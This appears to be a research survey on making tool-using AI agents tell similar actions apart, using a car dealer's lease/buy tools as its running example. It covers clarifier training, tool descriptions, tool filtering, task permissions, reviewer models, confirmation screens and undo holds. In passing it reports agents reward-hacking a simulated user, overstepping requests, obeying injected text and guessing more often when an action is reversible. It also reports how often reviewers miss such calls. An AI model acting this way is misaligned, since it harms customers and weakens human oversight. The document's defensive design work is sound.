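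Averaged over five agents, the trained clarifier raised task success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task and left success at 23.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, which ranked second to DeepSeek-R1 on this measure, the two clarifiers led to almost equal success, at 39.7% and 39.6%, but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task and the untrained one asked 2.7.

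The design has a serious weakness for contracts, because the clarifier asks questions only after a tool call. In one conversation, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" without saying whether that limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the rule to get approval first. At the car dealer, the clarifier could ask "Lease or buy?" after `purchase_vehicle` had already written the contract.

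### Counting the possible tool arguments

CIGAsk and the clarifier both learn from the probability of a known target. Structured-uncertainty methods instead calculate uncertainty from the possible values of a tool's arguments. In Suri and colleagues' example, a user says, "Call Alex from work." Two contacts are named Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent can call without asking. Maya has both a home and a work number, so the agent needs to ask which one to use before texting her.

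SAGE-Agent calculates the certainty of a call by multiplying the certainties of its arguments. Suppose a customer asks to lease "the blue hatchback", the dealer has two, and leases run for 24, 36 or 48 months. Any complete call has a certainty of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Asking about the car would raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. Asking about the term would raise it to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. SAGE-Agent would ask about the term first because it has more options, even if getting the car wrong would be worse for the customer. It also subtracts a penalty for asking about the same argument again.

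With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent made 59.7% of the correct calls for ambiguous requests on ClarifyBench, compared with 55.7% for the best alternative, and asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56. Li and colleagues, who built PROUR, later ran it beside the information-gain clarifier on τ-bench:

| Method | Average success | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 17.4% | – | 28.9 |
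| SAGE-Agent | 21.1% | 1.9 | 34.5 |
| Information-gain clarifier | 22.9% | 2.7 | 23.6 |

The gap in success is small, but SAGE-Agent took far more steps.

SAGE-Agent calculates which questions to ask and needs no training, but Suri and colleagues also used the idea to train models. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the agent's certainty, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty, so a correct question asked at a certainty of 1/6 would keep five-sixths of its reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, in which a model must call a tool, ask, decline or answer directly. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after the same training without the weighting. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 62.9%, compared with 45.1% without the weighting.

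Those figures come from the best of three runs, with the model writing its response freely. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave each possible response, the weighting did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning (35.9% against 38.4% for the 3B model). The training seems to have changed what the model writes more than how it ranks the options.

Counting argument values works poorly when it's unclear which tool to use. "Get me A417" supplies everything that `purchase_vehicle` needs but leaves out the lease length that `lease_vehicle` needs. In SAGE-Agent's procedure, a call with no missing arguments has a certainty of 1 and is made without asking, so the agent would buy the car. A reward weighted the same way would give little or no credit for asking whether to lease or buy. SAGE-Agent starts by treating all the proposed tools as equally likely, but that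 doesn't help if a complete call always passes the threshold.

### Putting minimal pairs into training

A training set could teach the difference by grouping two clear requests with a vague one. All three would end with "A417 on your standard terms", so that no other detail is missing.

| Agent's habit | "Lease..." | "Buy..." | "Get me..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys | Wrong | Right | Guesses |
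| Always asks | Needless question | Needless question | Right |
| Follows a clear verb but guesses without one | Right | Right | Guesses |
| Follows a clear verb and asks without one | Right | Right | Right |

Only the last habit succeeds on all three requests. Scoring them together would therefore expose an agent that had merely learned to ask more, as well as one that treated "lease" and "buy" as the same instruction. After the vague request, the simulated user would want a lease in half the runs and a purchase in the other half, so the agent would have to use the user's reply to choose correctly.

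The training set would need varied examples. If "get" always led to a question, the model might learn to ask whenever it saw that word. So the set should also include requests with "get" that lead to a call, such as "Get me A417 on a lease", or "Get me A417" when the customer had said in the previous message that they wanted to buy it. Paraphrases such as "purchase" would test whether the model had learned more than two particular words. The developer could leave some pairs, such as return and exchange, out of training to test whether the model applies what it learned to new pairs.

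As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an agent on sets like this. The closest datasets pair a clear instruction with an ambiguous one, and researchers have used them for testing. *AmbiK* (2025) has 1,000 such pairs for a kitchen robot. In one pair, the clear instruction asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous one says only "a mug" when there are two kinds. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) generated pairs about blocks and bowls to test whether debate helps several models detect ambiguity. Neither dataset has a second clear instruction that calls for a different action, so they can't reveal collapse.

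*AmbiSteer* (2026) uses contrasting pairs to make models that interpret images more alert to ambiguity, but each pair keeps the same question and changes the response. The researchers also checked 1,928 questions labelled ambiguous in a dataset and, after looking at the pictures, judged only 995 to be ambiguous. In CIGAsk, wrongly labelling a clear instruction as ambiguous would reward a needless question. In the dealer example, whether "Get me A417" is ambiguous depends on the customer's file and the available tools, so an annotator would have to see both.

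### Users who always know the answer

All of these training methods depend on simulated users or known answers. Deng and colleagues first used a cooperative simulated user, who revealed more of the goal in response to almost any question. The clarifier soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything else to say. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without learning the intended skill. The researchers replaced this user with a stricter one who answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

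A simulated user can also spoil the training by answering badly. When Li, Wu and Meng trained CIGAsk with a 3-billion-parameter simulated user instead of GPT-4o, the share of ambiguous requests CIGAsk asked about fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller user's reply matched its assigned intention in only one. In one mismatch, it was asked which expense it meant and named research and development, though its assigned intention was selling and administrative costs. A 7-billion-parameter user got all eight right, and CIGAsk trained with it performed nearly as well as when trained with GPT-4o.

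Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators and found that the two agreed on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is reasonable agreement for factual questions, but they still disagreed in almost one case in five, and the comparison doesn't test how people respond to a contract they only partly understand. Real customers may be less accurate than either the simulated user or the annotators. Some don't know the difference between a lease and a loan, and others will change their minds after seeing the monthly payment.

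### Needless questions and unfamiliar tools

Better training reduces needless questions but doesn't eliminate them. Even SAGE-Agent, which asked the fewest questions in its comparison, averaged 1.08 questions per task with GPT-4o when the request already contained all the information the agent needed. More questions can also distract the agent. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions their clarifier could ask, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell.

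The evidence that this training transfers to new tasks is encouraging but narrow. The information-gain clarifier learned only from retail tasks and helped with airline ones. PROUR, whose questions come from a model trained with a similar reward, also learned only from retail tasks, but it raised success on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark from 13.7% to 27.2%. CIGAsk still asked sparingly on new material, requesting clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two trivia and search sets, and it answered about as accurately as the original model.

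However, all the tool tests were in customer service, where the agent often needs the same kinds of detail, such as an order number or a payment method. A clarifier could do well by learning to ask for those. None of the tests checked whether its training carried over to a new pair of tools with similar descriptions but different consequences, as the car dealer would need it to.

### Rewards that ignore the cost of a wrong action

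The clarifier's reward can favor trivial questions, because every token of the goal counts equally. Suppose the goal is 50 tokens long and only one of them distinguishes leasing from buying. If the customer's reply raises that token's probability from 50% to almost 100%, the reward is ln 2 / 50, or about 0.014. The question about the gift card earned 0.65 because the reply contained a long number that no model could have predicted. Training would therefore reward asking for a card number much more than asking which contract the customer wants.

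Agents also ask extra questions when they try to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, which estimates how much the answer to a question would improve the result. But they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

CIGAsk avoids the problem of long goals because its target is a short answer, but its bonus is the same 0.3 for every ambiguous request. SAGE-Agent's objective gives one point for the right call and zero for any other, so a wrong call that buys a car scores the same as one that fetches a brochure.

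Suppose training deducts 1 point for any wrong call and 0.05 for any question. The best policy is then to ask whenever confidence is below 95%. Under the earlier decision rule, if a question costs $5, that threshold is too high when a mistake costs $20 and too low when it costs $4,000.

A developer could instead penalize each mistake according to its estimated harm, so that an unwanted purchase counts 800 times as much as a question. Dong and colleagues already weigh the stakes this way when an agent is running, and the same calculation could supply a training reward. This would require estimates of the harm from misusing each tool, and enough serious mistakes during training for the model to learn from them. A simulated dealership could provide those mistakes without real purchases.

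## Clearer tools and confirmation before the action runs

A car dealer who uses another company's model usually can't retrain it, but can change its tools, permissions and approval screen. Each change stops some unwanted purchases and misses others, because these purchases have different causes. The agent may have ignored the word "lease", or the customer may have written "Get me A417" without saying whether to buy or lease it, or written "buy" by mistake.

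### Descriptions that state the commitment

These invented descriptions show how the dealer could replace two identical ones:

| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `lease_vehicle` | "Gets the customer a car on agreed terms." | "Signs a lease. The customer pays to use the car for a fixed term, does not own it and must return it. Ending early costs extra. Use only if the customer has asked to lease. To make the customer the owner, use `purchase_vehicle`. If the customer has not chosen, ask." |
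| `purchase_vehicle` | "Gets the customer a car on agreed terms." | "Signs a purchase contract. The customer becomes the owner, owes the full price and cannot hand the car back. Use only if the customer has asked to buy or own the car. Wanting monthly payments is not enough, because leases have them too. If the customer has not chosen, ask." |

*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of rewriting. It runs an agent on example requests with known correct calls. A second model reads the errors, then edits the agent's general instructions and the descriptions of the tools involved. The method keeps edits that raise the agent's score. On a test with 500 tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool for 82.3% of requests, up from 73.0%. A method that edited only the general instructions reached 77.2%, so the new descriptions probably account for about half of the gain.

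However, the edits did little to distinguish similar tools. The researchers found 37 groups of tools whose names began alike, such as `get_user_`, and measured how similar in meaning the descriptions in each group were. Similarity fell in only 6 groups. The largest drop, from 0.668 to 0.502, was between two tools whose names began with `get_ip_`. Of the 55 descriptions that the method changed, 28 gained advice on how to format an argument and at most 17 on when to choose one tool over another.

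This may be because the method edits a tool's description only after an error involving that tool, and most of the groups may have caused no errors in the examples. A dealer who tried the method would need to include lease/buy minimal pairs in the examples, or the confusion might never appear. The count of groups would also have missed the dealer's tools, because the names `lease_vehicle` and `purchase_vehicle` begin differently.

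Some of the edits would be dangerous if applied to tools that enter into contracts. The new description of `web_search` includes the words "PREFERRED for general-purpose web, article, and paper discovery", to distinguish it from a more specialized tool called `search`. This default is sensible when both tools search the web, but the word "PREFERRED" in the description of `purchase_vehicle` could make the agent buy whenever it was in doubt.

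*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026), a study of a system in commercial use, found that one rewrite by a language model achieved most of the available improvement.

A better description helps when the agent ignores "lease" because it can't tell the tools apart, and the instruction to ask may help with "Get me A417". Neither change helps a customer who writes "buy" by mistake. A better description also won't fix every case where the agent ignores a word, since Chen found that models can pick the wrong tool even while giving the right description the most attention.

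### Showing only the next tool

A harness can also hide tools that the agent doesn't need yet. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose causal minimal tool filtering, which records what information each tool needs and what it produces. For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", it works like this:

1. List what the agent knows: the date, a description of the appointment and the new time.
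2. State the goal, which is an updated calendar event.
3. Find every tool that could run with the known information, add what it would produce, and repeat until some sequence reaches the goal. Here `update_event` needs the event's ID, and `search_events` produces one, so the shortest sequence is `search_events` followed by `update_event`.
4. Show the model only `search_events`.
5. After that call, add the event's ID to the known information and search again. The model now sees only `update_event`.

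The model never sees `create_event` or `delete_event`, although both have to do with calendars.

The researchers tested the method on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 tools and four models.

| Tools the model could see | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| The ten that best matched the request's words | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
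| Every tool that could run at that point | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next tool in that sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Two of the short lists did worse than the full list, possibly because they left out tools the task required or kept similar tools it didn't need. The earlier tests with similar distractors showed that even one wrong tool can do harm if it closely resembles the right one.

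The 99% reflects the filter more than the models. The filter received the correct goal and an accurate record of every tool, and a model that sees only one tool can hardly choose a wrong one. Stronger models also had less to gain. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when it saw all 100 tools. The filter mainly made Claude Sonnet 4 cheaper to run, because the model processed about 93% less text.

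### When the filter has the wrong goal

At the dealer, the goal is either a signed lease or a signed purchase contract. If the program that sets the goal misclassifies a lease request as a purchase, the filter hides `lease_vehicle` and shows only `purchase_vehicle`. The agent then can't choose the lease tool, even if it would have chosen correctly from the full list.

Careless records would have the same effect. If the dealer recorded the result of both tools as "car obtained", each tool would reach the goal in one step, and the filter would have to break the tie. Suresh Babu and Iyer used a fixed rule for ties in their experiments. With such a rule, the dealer's filter would show every customer the same tool, and the collapse rate would be 100% however accurately the model interpreted the verbs.

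*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) added a step that checks the goal first. A model lists possible goals and gives each a confidence score. If the top score is low, or barely ahead of the next, the harness shows the agent a question instead of a tool. The method treats this question as an ordinary action that requires an unclear goal and produces a clear one. The researchers tested the method on 120 tasks with 32 tools and seven models. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

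| Method | Average of seven models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all the tools | 53.5% | 97.5% | 29.2% |
| Filter for the likeliest goal | 80.1% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Filter, but ask if the goal is unclear | 97.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Filter for the correct goal | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Filtering for a guessed goal helped the weaker model a lot but made Claude Opus 4.8 perform worse than it did with no filter. A dealer with a strong model should therefore add a filter only if it also checks the goal.

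Asking cut the share of runs that pursued the wrong goal from 19.4% to 2.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from ambiguous requests such as "handle my appointment", where the share fell from 46.8% to 2.1%. On clear requests, the system asked a needless question in 16.8% of runs and still pursued the wrong goal in 5.0%. Because the method relies on a confidence score, it misses mistakes the system is confident about, so it suits "Get me A417" much better than a request to "lease" that the system has read as "buy". It also doesn't help a customer who chose the wrong word, because the system will infer a goal that matches that word.

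### Permissions for one task

Permissions can stop a call after the model has chosen it. In email, for example, a harness can treat reading, drafting and sending as separate rights and grant only those that the task requires. The dealer could do the same:

| Request | Look up cars | Draft a contract | Sign a lease | Sign a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a lease on A417" | Yes | No | No | No |
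| "Draft a lease on A417" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Lease A417" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Get me A417" | Yes | Yes | Not until the customer chooses | Not until the customer chooses |

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an agent instructed to search a mailbox and send nothing. Planted text in a document told it to send a message, and it tried. The call went through when the agent had broad access, but the system refused it when the agent's rights were limited to the task. The same limit would stop an agent that overstepped on its own, as many did in AuthorizationBench. Because the limit is in the harness, summarizing a long conversation can't remove it, as Summer Yue suspects happened to her instruction.

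Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should check each tool call against what a person delegated, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. Companies rarely set permissions task by task for employees because it takes too much work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

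But that program can misread the text. If the same model sets the permissions and chooses the tool, it may read "lease" as "buy" both times. Using separate programs for these two steps would help, and having the customer press a "lease" or "buy" button would be safer still. With either safeguard, a customer who chooses "buy" by mistake still gives the agent permission to buy.

Permissions also block some legitimate work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a program that blocks important actions that break the user's written limits. With two small models, forbidden actions fell from 110 to 13 in 240 runs that contained an attack, while completed tasks fell from 214 to 206 in 240 harmless runs. The loss was much larger when the program's records had gaps and it blocked every action it couldn't judge, which cut the completion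 of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

Sorting tools into broad permission categories introduces errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user had banned one category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Even perfect sorting would not help the dealer much, because leasing and buying both involve spending money.

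### Comparing the call with the request

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews calls that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The reviewer's instructions are to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

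A reviewer like this would suit the dealer because it would compare "I'd like to lease A417" with the call to `purchase_vehicle` and should catch the mismatch, unless it confuses the two actions as the agent did. It might also stop a purchase after a vague request like "Get me A417". In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block that call because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. But if the customer writes "buy" by mistake, the call matches the request, so there is no mismatch for the reviewer to catch.

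In tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls from real work at Anthropic, but it missed 17% of 52 real calls in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but then read too much into the user's words. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

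### What a confirmation has to state

Suppose the dealer's agent always buys, even when the customer asks to lease, and the harness asks the customer to approve each contract. If the screen shows only "Proceed?", a customer who asked to lease and one who asked to buy both have good reason to say yes. Their answers can't reveal that the agent treats both requests the same way, because the screen doesn't show which contract it chose. If the screen shows "Buy this car for $30,000; you will own it", the customer who asked to lease can see the mistake.

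| Confirmation | Agent ignored "lease" | Customer wrote "Get me A417" | Customer wrote "buy" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed?" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Confirm purchase?" | Can catch it | Can catch it | Probably misses it, because it repeats the customer's word |
| "Buy this car for $30,000; you will own it" | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

The harness should write this sentence from the call itself. A model that has confused the two contracts might describe a lease while calling `purchase_vehicle`, and the customer would think they were approving a lease. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the recorded tool and arguments, and checking again if they change after approval. They also recommend quoting the user's original instruction. At the dealer, "You wrote: I'd like to lease" directly above "Buy this car" would make the mismatch hard to overlook.

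One study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the actions broke the user's stated limits. In one case, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent was about to send a file built from the full invoices.

| What the screen showed | Approved forbidden actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
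| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance, since each screen had only 20 users. The study therefore gives good reason to reject "Proceed?" but weaker evidence for any particular wording. A lease/buy confirmation may work better than these figures suggest, because the customer can see that "buy" is wrong without knowing the earlier steps. However, the volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and they still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions on the best screen.

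### Approval fatigue

People stop reading confirmations if they see too many. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

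Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it is a reason for the dealer not to ask for approval of every stock lookup.

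Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts, but they didn't help in Yan's main experiment. In that experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day, and seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request.

| Who decided | Actions beyond the request that were blocked | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
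| A model allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that their rules required them to review. The model in the second row had flagged all seven excessive actions, but users approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For instance, most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. It is harder to see why anyone would want the agent to read their private messages, but 17 of the 23 people whose rules led to that question said yes.

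Confirmations should therefore be rare and should come before actions that are hard to undo. Some large companies already separate actions by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. This fits what users seem to want. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, found that they wanted confirmation for a task that was irreversible and visible to others, but not for high stakes alone. The study couldn't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility.

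Asking only at the end of a long task is also a poor choice. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmations during a task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. At the dealer, the agent should confirm the type of contract before it arranges insurance and delivery.

A confirmation that nobody reads may leave the customer worse off. Under the US rule on electronic errors, a customer who had a chance to correct a mistake before the contract was made can lose the right to cancel it.

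### Time to undo

An undo period gives the customer another chance to notice the mistake. It can help in all three cases because it depends on the customer recognizing the wrong result, whatever caused it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action can restore the earlier state exactly. By this definition, archiving an email is usually reversible because the customer can move it back to the inbox, but buying a car is not if canceling the purchase incurs a fee.

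*Can You Undo It?* (2026) separates exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects, and argues that having an undo command is not enough to let an agent act alone. The system also needs a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a tested way of doing so, and the restoration must not destroy work done since. An agent that "undoes" a purchase by selling the car back has not restored the earlier state if the car has lost value.

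Outside services also limit what can be undone. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes ordinary language, proposes that every call return the conditions for undoing it, such as a deadline. Some services might reverse an action but not the payment. If one call sets off several others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. For example, if the dealer allows 24 hours to cancel and the lender allows 12, the customer must cancel within 12 hours.

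The dealer's safest option is to delay the effect instead of reversing it. The harness could hold a signed order for 24 hours before it takes payment, registers the car or informs the lender. Suppose canceling during the hold costs $50, 80% of customers with an unwanted purchase notice in time, and the rest lose the usual $4,000. The average loss per unwanted purchase falls from $4,000 to $840, but every genuine buyer waits a day for the car.

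The 80% depends on what the customer reads after the purchase. "All done!" is as vague as "Proceed?". A clearer message states the result and the cancellation deadline: "You have bought A417 for $30,000. You can cancel for $50 until 3 p.m. tomorrow."

Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

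An undo period may also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents and found that in one kind of task, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the requested action was reversible. Agents also can't be relied on to point out a doubtful choice before acting. In another test, which involved an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that a second record had also matched the request in 63% of the runs where it acted, but only after cancelling. A dealer that adds a 24-hour hold should therefore rerun its lease/buy pairs, both with and without telling the agent about the hold, to see whether knowing about it makes the agent guess more often.
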